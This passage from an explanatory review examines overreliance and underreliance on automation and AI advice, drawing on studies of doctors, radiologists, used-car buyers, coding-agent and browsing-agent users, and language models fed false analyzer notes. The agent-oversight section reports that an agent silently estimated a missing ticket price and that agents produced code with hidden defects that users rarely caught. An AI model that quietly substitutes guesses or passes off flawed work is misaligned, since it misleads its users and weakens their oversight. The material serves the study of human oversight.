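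Trust can have a large effect on how much each person relies on a machine even when trust and reliance are only weakly correlated across people. Two operators may both lose some trust in a controller after it fails, and so use it less. But if one of them is busier or less sure of his own skill, he may still use it more than the other operator does, even though he trusts it less than the other does. Comparing the two would hide the effect of trust on each.

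People who are generally inclined to trust automation can be better at monitoring it. Lee and See report an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which a questionnaire measured people's potential for complacency. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, high scorers detected 53.4% of its failures and low scorers detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to how well a machine performs. Because the questionnaire measured a general tendency rather than trust in that particular machine, the result is stronger evidence against personality as an explanation of misuse than against over-trust as one.

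Information about a system can also change how much people trust it without much changing how much they rely on it. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 1994 study by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system helped people calibrate their confidence in its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. In a 2008 study by Wang and colleagues of an aid for identifying targets in combat, however, people who did not know how reliable the aid was trusted it less and relied on it less than people who knew.

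In a recent study, Warren and colleagues asked 208 people to imagine that their job was to release assessments of whether claims were true or false. For each of eight claims, participants saw an AI system's prediction, its level of certainty, and the evidence it had used, then chose whether to use the prediction or do more research. Participants who reported more trust in the system used its predictions more often (r = .425), but trust accounted for only about 18% of the variation between people in how often they did so. Those who trusted the system more also used the evidence less (r = −.29). One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

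The trust scale had ten statements, which participants rated after they had finished all eight claims. Six were about whether the system was competent, honest and well-intentioned. The other four were about willingness to depend on it, such as whether the participant would feel comfortable acting on its information. In Lee and See's terms, those four are closer to an intention to rely than to the attitude of trust. This overlap probably makes the correlation stronger than it would be with a scale that measured only the attitude. Since the ratings came last, some participants may also have reported trust in the system because they had just used it so often.

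The study's figures are also inconsistent. Warren and colleagues report an overall correlation of .425, but negative correlations (−.35, −.17 and −.35) in the three groups of participants, who saw different kinds of explanation. Combining groups can reverse the direction of a correlation, but only when the groups' averages differ considerably. Here, mean trust in each group was between 32.0 and 33.9 on a scale from 10 to 50, and the groups used the AI's prediction for between 52% and 58% of the claims. With averages this close, negative correlations in every group would give a negative correlation overall. The minus signs may be a mistake, but even without them, groups this similar, with correlations no higher than .35, could not produce .425 together. The study is therefore weak evidence about how strong the link is.

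Even a reliable figure of this kind would describe trust and reliance without showing whether either was excessive. The AI was right about four claims and wrong about four, and a participant who used only its correct predictions would count as equally reliant as one who used only its incorrect predictions. Similarly, no score on the trust scale, which runs from 10 to 50, corresponds to the right amount of trust in a system that is right half the time. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure how competently people use generative AI, warns that a high or low trust score alone cannot establish good judgment. It proposes looking at whether people's trust changes with evidence of the system's performance, and whether their actions suit the risk of the task.

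## How do misuse and disuse carry over to advice from AI?

Researchers who study advice from AI have adapted the categories of misuse and disuse to people who accept or reject a recommendation instead of switching a machine on or off. They say people over-rely on AI when they accept wrong advice and under-rely on it when they reject correct advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) uses these definitions in a review of 22 experiments.

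The new definitions make reliance easier to measure. A doctor who takes advice makes a separate decision about each patient, and a researcher can count those decisions, whereas an officer's reliance on an autopilot can last for hours and consists largely of things he doesn't do. The definitions also change what overreliance means. Suppose a doctor accepts a program's suggestions for 100 patients without reading them, and 95 are right. In the 1997 sense she arguably misuses the program with all 100 patients, because she never monitors it. In the newer sense she over-relies on it only with the five patients for whom it was wrong, and the definition doesn't settle whether she is at fault in those cases.

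She must also decide whether to open the program, which is closer to the older choice of whether to switch a machine on. Most of the experiments below leave out that decision by showing every participant the advice.

### The judge-advisor experiment

The usual experiment treats the person as a judge and the AI as an advisor. It has three steps:

1. The person answers a question alone.
2. She sees the AI's advice.
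3. She gives a final answer, which may or may not differ from her first.

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) ran this experiment with laypeople answering science questions and with doctors diagnosing patients from lists of symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage, and then answered again. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10 before moving on.

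Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, explain that researchers need the first answer to tell whether the advice changed anything, even though only the final answer affects the patient. Suppose a doctor first answers "flu", the program gives the same answer, and the patient has pneumonia. The doctor's final answer matches the program's wrong advice, but she would have made the same mistake alone.

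Like some of the students in the soldier-spotting experiments, a judge gives an answer before she sees the machine's, although she can then revise it. This design could therefore understate how readily people follow advice they see before thinking about the problem. Raees and Papangelis count 20 experiments that asked for a first answer and four that showed the advice from the start, with some using both methods.

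### Eight cases, three sets of labels

If the first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, there are eight possible cases. Raees and Papangelis compare how three views of reliance label them, in a table that Casolin and colleagues had published in an earlier version:

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
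| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | No label | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | No label | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
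| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | No label | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | No label | Beneficial reliance |

In the traditional view, reliance counts as appropriate whenever the person's final answer is right. When the final answer is wrong, the person over-relied if the advice was also wrong and under-relied if the advice was right. The person's first answer doesn't affect the classification.

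Schemmer and colleagues introduced the appropriateness view in 2023. It covers only the four cases in which either the person or the AI was right at first, but not both, and it has two measures:

Relative AI reliance = cases of correct AI reliance / all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

Relative self-reliance = cases of correct self-reliance / all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

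Both run from 0 to 1, and a person who always recognized the better answer would score 1 on each.

In their dominance view, Cabitza and colleagues ask whether the technology swayed the person and whether this did any good. "Beneficial" means only that the final answer was right, and "detrimental" that it was wrong. "Over-reliance" means that the person gave up her own answer for the AI's, and "self-reliance" that she kept it against the AI's advice.

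These vocabularies conflict when a doctor first suspects a pulled muscle, then switches to a program's suggestion of a blood clot in the lung. If the patient does have a clot, her decision is "correct AI reliance" in the appropriateness view and "beneficial over-reliance" in the dominance view. She does not seem to have relied on the program too much, so the second label makes sense only if "over" means that the advice overrode her own answer. Anyone who pooled figures for "over-reliance" from different papers could count her success as a failure.

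Even the two views with similar vocabularies can give very different figures for the same behavior. Imagine a doctor who decides whether each of 100 scans shows a fracture, with a program that is right about 80 of them:

| | Program right (80 scans) | Program wrong (20 scans) |
|---|---|---|
| Her first answer was right | 60: she keeps her answer every time | 12: she keeps her answer 9 times and gives it up 3 times |
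| Her first answer was wrong | 20: she switches to the right answer 10 times | 8: she keeps her answer every time |

Her relative AI reliance is 10/20, or 0.5, and her relative self-reliance is 9/12, or 0.75. In the traditional view, she over-relied on the program in 11 of the 20 cases where it was wrong, or 55%. But in eight of those 11 cases, she had already made the same mistake as the program. In the appropriateness view, she switched to wrong advice in only 3 of 12 cases, or 25%.

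The lower figure seems a better measure of the program's influence, but it may miss some of it. Perhaps the doctor had doubts about those eight scans and would have looked again if the program had not agreed with her. Comparing her first and final answers cannot reveal this.

The table also works properly only when a question has two possible answers. In Srinivasan and Thomason's study, doctors chose among four diagnoses. If a doctor picks a wrong diagnosis, the AI recommends a different wrong one, and she keeps her own, then her first answer, the AI's advice and her final answer are all entered as "wrong". The traditional label would be over-reliance, although she rejected the advice. Srinivasan and Thomason avoid this problem by looking only at cases of disagreement and counting how often the person switched to the AI's answer.

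Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 10 use the traditional view, 10 the appropriateness view and 2 the dominance view. The traditional view is more common in the earlier studies, so the split may partly reflect a change in method over time. More of the experiments measured misuse than disuse, with 13 reporting overreliance and 8 reporting underreliance. All but two of the 22 experiments tested novices in the field.

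### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Psychologists had already studied similar behavior under other names. In *Algorithm aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported five studies in which participants watched a statistical model make forecasts, a person make them, both, or neither. Participants then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's future forecasts or on a person's. Those who had watched the model were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the person. Dietvorst and colleagues attributed this to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

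This is disuse in nearly the original sense, because participants turned down a better forecaster. They also decided in advance whether to use it instead of weighing each forecast, much like deciding whether to switch a machine on.

Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found what looked like the opposite in *Algorithm appreciation* (2019). Across six experiments, laypeople followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. In one experiment, they estimated a person's weight from a photograph, received advice, and could revise their estimate. For numerical answers like these, researchers can measure reliance by degree, with the "weight of advice":

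Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If someone first guesses 140 pounds, is advised that the answer is 160, and settles on 150, their weight of advice is 10/20, or 0.5. Ignoring the advice gives 0, and adopting it completely gives 1.

Algorithm appreciation is the closest this research came to misuse, but it is a poor match because people who give an algorithm more weight than they give a person may still give it too little. Logg and colleagues found disuse among experienced forecasters, who relied on the algorithm less than laypeople did and were less accurate as a result. The findings on algorithm appreciation and algorithm aversion also conflict less than they appear to. Dietvorst and colleagues found aversion mainly among people who had seen the algorithm make mistakes, and Logg and colleagues found that appreciation weakened when people had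 to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Srinivasan and Thomason's results suggest that the same group of doctors can lean toward misuse or disuse depending on how much they trust the AI at that moment. The doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when they had just reported high trust, and 8% when their trust was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when trust was low, and 40% otherwise.

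These figures are correlations, so they don't establish that trust caused the mistakes. A less skilled doctor might both trust the AI more and be worse at spotting its errors. The AI was a simulation that gave right answers at a preset rate, about 71% overall. The doctors were right 74% of the time on their own, so they had little to gain from following its advice indiscriminately.

Srinivasan and Thomason then had the AI give reasons for its answer when a participant's trust was low, and reasons the answer might be wrong when trust was high. Across the doctors and laypeople, this cut inappropriate reliance by up to 38%. Forcing people to pause reduced overreliance but not underreliance, plausibly because a pause gives people time to find a mistake but no new reason to believe an AI they distrust. However, few users outside a laboratory will rate their trust after every question, and attempts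 to infer trust from the interaction alone were inaccurate.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which wrong advice had a larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. The drop was smaller among very experienced radiologists, from 82.3% to 45.5%. Because this AI was also simulated, the figures show how radiologists respond to advice they think comes from an AI, not how often a real product would mislead them.

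Language models might be even more persuasive because they write their advice in fluent prose. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) tested their effect on doctors diagnosing rare blood diseases. Lists of possible diagnoses from a model significantly improved the performance of less experienced doctors but not of specialists. Biased responses greatly reduced this improvement, so the less experienced doctors also had the most to lose from bad advice. Making the model reason at greater length did not solve the problem.

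A randomized trial from 2024 appears to show disuse instead. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 doctors worked through written cases, some with a language model and some with only their usual resources. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. If the doctors saw good advice and rejected it, they relied on the model too little. But they had to decide when to consult it and what to ask, so they may never have seen its best answers. The scores are consistent with both explanations.

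In a real consultation, a doctor may not have a first answer to compare with the final one. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a randomized study in which a language model made suggestions while doctors were still gathering information and forming hypotheses. The study found a sign of overreliance. This would have been easier to measure if each doctor had committed to a diagnosis before the first suggestion, but the researchers wanted to test suggestions made before doctors had reached one.

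### Showing how the AI reached its advice

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested whether people catch more of an AI's mistakes when they can see how it reached its conclusion. They asked 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars to judge whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable or too high.

A language model assessed each car three times: once from the photographs, once from the technical details, and once from both. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see only the combined verdict or the two separate verdicts as well. Half of each group also received written explanations. The combined verdict was right for 75% of the cars, whether or not the separate verdicts agreed with each other.

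People who saw only the combined verdict accepted it 67.8% of the time when it was right and rejected it 43.8% of the time when it was wrong. Among those who saw the separate verdicts and the explanations, the figures were 77.4% and 35.4%. For every 100 cars, the fuller display led people to accept about seven more right verdicts, which reduced disuse, but to catch two fewer wrong ones, which increased misuse. Their overall accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.9%, but only because they agreed more often with an AI that was usually right.

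When the separate verdicts agreed, seeing them lowered the share of wrong advice that people rejected from 37.5% to 25%. Seeing them made almost no difference when they conflicted. Participants seem to have treated agreement as confirmation, although both verdicts came from the same model and agreement did not make the advice any more likely to be right. The mistake is understandable, because agreement between independent sources is often informative and nobody told participants during the task which of their answers were right.

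Disuse was more common than misuse as a share of all trials. Over all four groups, participants rejected right advice in 20.8% of trials and accepted wrong advice in about 15%. But the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so there was much more right advice to reject. Misuse was more common as a share of each kind of advice, since participants accepted about 61% of the wrong advice and rejected about 28% of the right advice. They would have scored 75% by accepting everything, more than any of the four groups achieved.

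Mishra and colleagues showed people the advice from the start, without first recording their own answers, so the results distinguish only four cases instead of eight. Some of the people who "accepted" the advice would have given the same answer without it, which makes the level of reliance in each group hard to interpret. The differences between groups are more trustworthy, because random assignment should have spread such people evenly across them.

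### AI agents and the return of monitoring

An AI agent carries out a multi-step task instead of recommending an answer, so its user again has to supervise a running machine. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who regularly use agents to write software. The developers set limits before giving an agent a task, planned the work with it, watched it run, and reviewed the result. Because agent-written code is difficult to review, some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Twelve of the developers worked for the researchers' company. All 17 had experience with agents, so less experienced users may well supervise them differently.

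In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed an automatic check, and in two it passed the check but contained a defect. The instructions explained that the check covered only basic functions. Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 defects that passed the check and had a usable result. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

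These were omission errors, and the passed check played much the same role as the green "OK" light in the 1993 experiment on complacency. But in 65 of the 71 cases, participants went beyond the required check, such as by rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to look over its own code. The officers of the Royal Majesty similarly plotted their position every hour with coordinates from the faulty GPS. In one task, the agent's billing program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The supplied example might not expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Participants produced evidence that could have revealed the defect in 35 cases, but in five of those they did not recognize what it meant.

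Dissanayake and colleagues liken the pattern to automation complacency, but lack of skill probably explains some of it. Beginners fixed 16.7% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57.1%, though the groups had only six and seven people. Unlike people in the complacency experiments, participants also had no second task competing for their attention. Everyday use may be closer to those experiments. One person the researchers interviewed beforehand described scrolling through YouTube while an agent worked.

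The order of the tasks provides better evidence for complacency. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed one task correctly in between. This fits what Parasuraman and colleagues found, that people watch a machine more closely when its reliability keeps changing. However, this evidence is only suggestive, because the 1 in 11 figure comes from just six people and the defects varied greatly in difficulty.

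A clearer record of the agent's work might make monitoring easier. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied this with an agent that uses a web browser. In one task, people asked it how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three users noticed.

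The researchers then tried several ways of summarizing what the agent had done. Participants recognized 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, though the displays were paired with different tasks. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had looked reasonable. In a final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface around the list. Participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. The study had only 12 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest gain in accuracy.

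## Where do the categories blur?

A person can misuse a machine by relying on it too much and also disuse it by relying on it too little. Misuse and disuse differ in this way from driving too fast and driving too slowly, which a driver can't do at once.

### Both errors in one person

Suppose a program suggests diagnoses for 100 patients and is right about 80 of them. A doctor accepts a suggestion whenever it quotes a medical textbook, which happens slightly more often when the program is wrong. She accepts 14 of the 20 wrong diagnoses and rejects 32 of the 80 right ones. She both over-relies and under-relies on the program by the definitions researchers use for AI advice.

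One doctor accepts 62 of a machine's diagnoses, some of them wrong. A colleague also accepts 62, all of them right. The first doctor makes 46 errors and the second makes 18, counting both wrong diagnoses accepted and right ones rejected. A single scale from accepting too little to accepting too much would still put them in the same place.

The number of errors depends on how readily a person accepts advice and how well she can tell right advice from wrong. If only her readiness changes, misuse and disuse behave like the ends of a scale, because accepting more advice reduces disuse and increases misuse. The fuller displays that Mishra and colleagues tested with used cars had roughly this effect. A person who can't tell right advice from wrong will make both errors unless she accepts everything or nothing. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses the appropriateness view's two separate measures,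 which can record both errors in the same person.

Participants in the used-car experiment made many errors of both kinds, but the averages don't show whether any one person made both. The figures could be similar if some people accepted almost everything and others rejected almost everything. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering quiz questions with AI help, similarly found that strong teams under-relied on the AI and weak teams over-relied on it. But it also gives a reason to expect both errors in one person. People judged the AI's answers by surface features, such as quotations, whereas the coherence of the reasoning was among the better predictors of whether an answer was right.

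### Acting on alarms and trusting silence

An alarm gives its operator two kinds of information, since its silence also means something. Joachim Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguishes two responses to it. "Compliance" is acting when the alarm sounds. "Reliance" is refraining from action or precautions while it is silent, which is much narrower than the usual meaning of the word and might be better called reliance on silence. An operator can do too much or too little of each:

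| | Too much | Too little |
|---|---|---|
| **Compliance** | He acts on a false alarm without checking it (misuse). | He ignores a true alarm (disuse). |
| **Reliance on silence** | He overlooks a fault that the alarm missed (misuse). | He keeps checking a gauge that the alarm already covers well (disuse). |

The same alarm can warrant very different levels of trust when it sounds and when it stays silent. In the earlier example of a rare hazard, only about 2% of the alarms were real, but the alarm's silence was wrong in just 1 of 94,906 cases. An operator who doubts every alarm but never worries about the silence is therefore judging the system correctly.

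In principle, false alarms should therefore reduce only compliance, and misses should reduce only reliance on silence. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this with 32 students, who used a joystick to follow a target while watching a gauge that was hard to read. In half of the 80 trials, the gauge left its safe range and the student had to press a key. Some students had no help. The others had an automated voice that announced these failures, and the researchers told them whether it would make mistakes and, if so, which kind.

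| Automated voice | True alarms | False alarms | Missed failures | Correct silences | Average response to a true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0.41 seconds |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 40 | 0.37 seconds |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 8 | 1.69 seconds |

As expected, students whose warning voice often missed failures still responded to its alarms at once, because they were always true, but also kept watching the gauge. These students accepted its silence in only 5% of the trials in which it missed a failure.

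False alarms affected both responses. Students who heard them took about four times as long to respond to a true alarm, presumably because they checked the gauge first. They also followed the target less accurately than students with the perfect voice, even while the voice was silent. They seem to have been watching the gauge unnecessarily, since silence in their group always meant that nothing was wrong.

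It is less clear that the students distrusted the alarm's silence. The voice alarm sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, so a student might have looked at the gauge early to be ready for the next one. Dixon and colleagues consider this explanation but point out that the students' decisions were slower, not faster. The slow response to true alarms is also hard to classify as disuse, because checking before acting is sensible when 32 of 72 alarms are false. Yet the same group went along with 35% of the false alarms, which looks like misuse.

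In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012) replaced silence with a visible signal. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images, each preceded by a red cue if the system had detected the digit and a green cue if it had not. Responses to the red cue did not measurably depend on whether the green cue was right 75% or 95% of the time. But when a quarter of the red cues were false alarms, students showed no sign of using the green cue, although it was right 90% of the time. Each condition had only 15 students, so the experiment could have missed a small effect of the green cue's accuracy on responses to the red one. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler (2014) report the same asymmetry in response times and call the two responses "separate, but related, forms of trust".

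The pattern does not appear everywhere. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites simulator studies in which drivers complied about equally often with warning systems that had different false-alarm rates. It also cites one in which false alarms helped, because drivers who ignored an unreliable system (disuse) avoided relying on it too much (misuse) and so were less affected when it missed a hazard.

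### Accepting part of an answer

A council officer asks a language model for a memo on whether to close a village library. She keeps the first paragraph and drops the second, which gives the wrong number of visitors. Her final memo still treats the closure as a matter of cost per visitor, as both of the model's paragraphs did, so it isn't obvious whether she accepted the model's advice.

One approach is to measure how much of the final text came from the model. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) scores this from 0 to 1, counting either near-verbatim copying alone or paraphrases as well. *Offloading Score* (2026) separates reusing a model's wording from applying its idea or structure in one's own form, which could cover the officer's framing. But the amount borrowed does not show whether it was too much. An officer who kept nine tenths of a memo after checking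 every figure would score high without over-relying, while another might score low because she wrote everything herself except one false figure, yet still have over-relied by copying that figure without checking it.

People can also accept a machine's answer without giving up their own. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2025), 34 people wrote replies for a customer-support assistant, using a reference document and a model's suggestions. They often added the model's text to a correct answer they had already written, even when the two conflicted. The eight-case table of reliance doesn't cover final answers that are partly right and partly wrong.

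Pressing "accept" does not prove that someone has judged the content. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) observes that when suggestions arrive in a batch, users can accept them all with one click, but to accept only a few they must evaluate and act on each one. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), some writers accepted any suggestion that did not contradict their plans, and some did not feel they were making a choice, because the suggestions appeared in the text automatically.

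It seems best to judge acceptance separately for each claim and assumption. A person accepts one if it shapes what she finally writes or does, whether or not she keeps the machine's wording. By that standard, the officer accepted the first paragraph and the framing but rejected the visitor figure. Acceptance in this sense is harder to measure than clicks, because a researcher needs some idea of what the person would have written alone. An outline she made before seeing the machine's output would help, although committing to an answer first can itself change how people treat advice.

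Even then, a framing is rarely right or wrong the way a visitor figure is. If the officer thought about it and agreed that cost was the main issue, she may have relied on the model appropriately. If she had meant to ask how older residents would reach the next library but forgot after reading the draft, the case for overreliance is much stronger.

### One decision or many months

Overreliance can occur in a single decision, whereas dependence builds up through repeated use. An engineer who has worked with a language model every day for a year depends on it, but is not over-relying on it if they check everything it writes. A colleague trying the model for the first time has had no chance to become dependent, but over-relies on it if they paste a faulty command into a live server without checking it.

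de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors*, surveyed 119 software professionals in 17 countries. They treat dependence as routine use of a tool because it is useful, overreliance as trust beyond what the tool can do, and addiction as compulsive use despite harmful consequences. Most participants said they would not be comfortable putting a model's code into production without human review. Yet about half often or very often turned to a model ahead of other resources, such as documentation or discussions with colleagues.

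The researchers interpret that preference as a sign of overreliance, but this is doubtful unless we know how good the alternatives were. Asking a model first and then checking its answer may be the fastest way to work. One participant they place in this category said losing access would have little effect, because they would wait until it came back. When participants imagined a day without these tools, 45 described slower or harder work, which fits dependence, and 35 expected little or no effect.

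The survey is harder to interpret on emotional reliance, which means turning to a model for comfort or relief instead of for answers. More than half of the participants chose "often" or "very often" for most of the ten questions about addiction-related behavior, and feeling restless without a model was among the frequent answers. But few people mentioned emotions in their written answers, so de Souza Santos and colleagues conclude that such behavior was marginal. The written question, however, asked how a day without the tools would affect their daily tasks, so it is unsurprising that they wrote about tasks. People can also rely on a model emotionally without receiving any wrong advice.

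A single survey cannot show whether anyone lost skill. To measure that, Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose testing people at intervals with the AI switched off:

Drift = (later unaided score − earlier unaided score) / time between the tests

If an engineer fixes 16 of 20 bugs unaided in January and 13 of 20 in July, her drift is (0.65 − 0.80) / 6 = −0.025, a loss of 2.5 percentage points a month. Di Santi and Florida tested the measure only in a computer simulation. With real engineers, a researcher would need a comparison group, because skills can fade for other reasons, such as a change of job.

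An engineer could lose skill by accepting a machine's suggestions even if every suggestion was right. A count of the wrong suggestions she accepted would show no overreliance, although she might have become less able to recognize the first wrong one.

### Disuse and reasoned refusal

A therapist won't upload her session notes to a program that writes summaries, because her patients spoke to her in confidence. A building inspector won't sign a report whose conclusions he couldn't explain in court. A student solves equations by hand because she wants to learn how.

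Disuse means neglecting automation that would have helped, so these three cases do not count as disuse, even though the program might have produced a good result in each. The people involved have aims that a correct answer alone does not serve. The student, for example, would learn little from having a machine solve her equations. Anyone who looked only at whether people used the program would wrongly record all three cases as disuse.

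One way to tell the difference is to ask whether the person would change her mind if she learned that the program was more accurate than she had thought. A paper mill operator who rejects a controller because he thinks he does better himself ought to reconsider, but the therapist has no reason to, because her objection wasn't about accuracy. This test identifies what kind of reason a person has, but not whether it is a good one. If the therapist's program runs on her own computer and sends nothing elsewhere, she may be giving up a useful tool to avoid a privacy risk that doesn't exist. People can also cite accountability when they just dislike a machine.

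Counts of rejected advice combine these reasons. The students in the soldier-spotting experiments who wanted to earn their reward by their own work had not necessarily underrated the detector, but they still counted among those who rejected it.

*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) defends refusal on different grounds. It argues that when community health workers in India, known as ASHAs, reject a chatbot's correct answer, they fall back on their training, supervisors and peers, so the chatbot has at worst failed to add value. Following a wrong answer could lead to a wrong dose. This is a good reason to worry more about overreliance in this setting, but the argument understates the harm refusal can do. If the chatbot had the right dose and the worker's training did not, her patient would be worse off because she refused. Her refusal also rests on a judgment about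 which source is more likely to be right, so it can be disuse in the ordinary sense.

### The two meanings of "misuse"

In AI policy, "misuse" usually means using a system to do harm on purpose, for example to write malware or commit fraud, rather than relying on it too much.

A fraudster who uses a language model to write fake bank emails, and edits each one carefully, misuses the model maliciously but does not over-rely on it. A clerk who pays the fraudster because her email filter raised no warning misuses the filter in the 1997 sense, without malice. Both kinds of misuse can occur together, for example if the fraudster believes the model's false output that nobody can trace his payments.

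The two meanings of misuse differ in what the person is trying to achieve. Whether the person acted deliberately is not a reliable way to tell them apart. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists being "typically unintentional" among the points on which definitions of overreliance agree, but an operator can knowingly misuse a machine in the 1997 sense without wanting anyone to come to harm. The two kinds also need different remedies, since a model that refuses to write fraudulent emails does not make the clerk more careful with her filter. A claim that a safeguard "halves misuse" is therefore hard to interpret unless its author specifies which kind.

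### When the user is a language model

The user who relies on a tool can itself be a machine. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) studied language models that look for security flaws in code using notes from an analyzer, a program that examines code without running it. They tested eleven model configurations from four companies on 916 pairs of functions, each pair containing a vulnerable version and a repaired one.

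Some notes were false assurances that a vulnerable function contained a safety check it lacked, and others were false alarms that a repaired function lacked a check it contained. Liu and Gao compared each kind with true notes about the same operations in the code, to separate the effect of a note being false from the effect of having a note at all.

False assurances reduced the share of vulnerable functions that one DeepSeek model detected from 75% to 64%. In a later replication, they significantly reduced detection by four of the seven models, by 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any configuration. They raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy from 67% to 79%, apparently because it checked the line in question and found the check there. The model disputed 80% of the false alarms in its answers, but only 28% of the false assurances. The pattern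 had exceptions, such as a model that labeled nearly everything vulnerable and hardly responded to either kind of false note.

Accepting a false assurance resembles a person's omission error, because in both cases a reassuring signal replaces a search. But the students who saw red and green cues tended to disregard reassurance from a system that often gave false alarms. This may be because they learned about the system's errors after every image, whereas the models judged each function separately and had no such history to learn from.

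A false assurance might also be harder to refute, since that requires showing that something is absent. Liu and Gao therefore asked the DeepSeek model to check each claim on its own. It refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, so most of the difference seems to come from whether the model checked the claims. Difficulty may still explain some of it. Among 57 pairs with both kinds of false note, the model refuted every false claim for 48 of the functions with false alarms but only 36 of those with false assurances.

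Parasuraman and Riley wrote about human operators, and some of the later vocabulary does not suit a language model. Lee and See's definition of trust requires having something to lose, and it is doubtful that a model does. The term "reliance" is easier to apply to a model, because Liu and Gao can measure how far a false note shifts its verdict without assuming anything about the model's attitude.

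Telling a model to be suspicious of the notes did not reliably help. The most promising instruction raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy under false assurances by 18 points on the functions used to choose that instruction, but by only 7 points on new functions, which was not significant. A separate step that checked every note and listed the ones the code contradicted worked better, raising accuracy on new functions from 54% to 66%. For a second model, from Alibaba, the gain was half as large and not significant.

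## Should overreliance be defined by what people do?

Researchers define overreliance by what people do, by how things turn out, or by how people reached their choice. Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues use all three definitions in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*. They start with what they describe as the common definition, which is adopting a system's output when it is wrong, or delegating to a system when one should not. For language models, they propose a definition based on outcomes instead, in which a person over-relies if she relies on the model and does not achieve the outcome she wanted. But when they count real incidents, they ask whether people relied on AI "without adequate verification, supervision, or critical evaluation".

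Suppose a traveler asks a language model whether she needs a visa and acts on its answer. The definitions can lead to different verdicts:

| What happens | Did she adopt a wrong output? | Did she rely on it and miss the outcome she wanted? | Did she rely on it without adequate checking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model wrongly tells her that she needs no visa. The embassy's website is out of date and agrees. Border officers turn her away. | Yes | Yes | No |
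| The model wrongly tells her that she needs no visa. She doesn't check, but a careless officer lets her in. | Yes | No | Yes |
| The model rightly tells her that she needs no visa. She doesn't check, and she gets in. | No | No | Yes |
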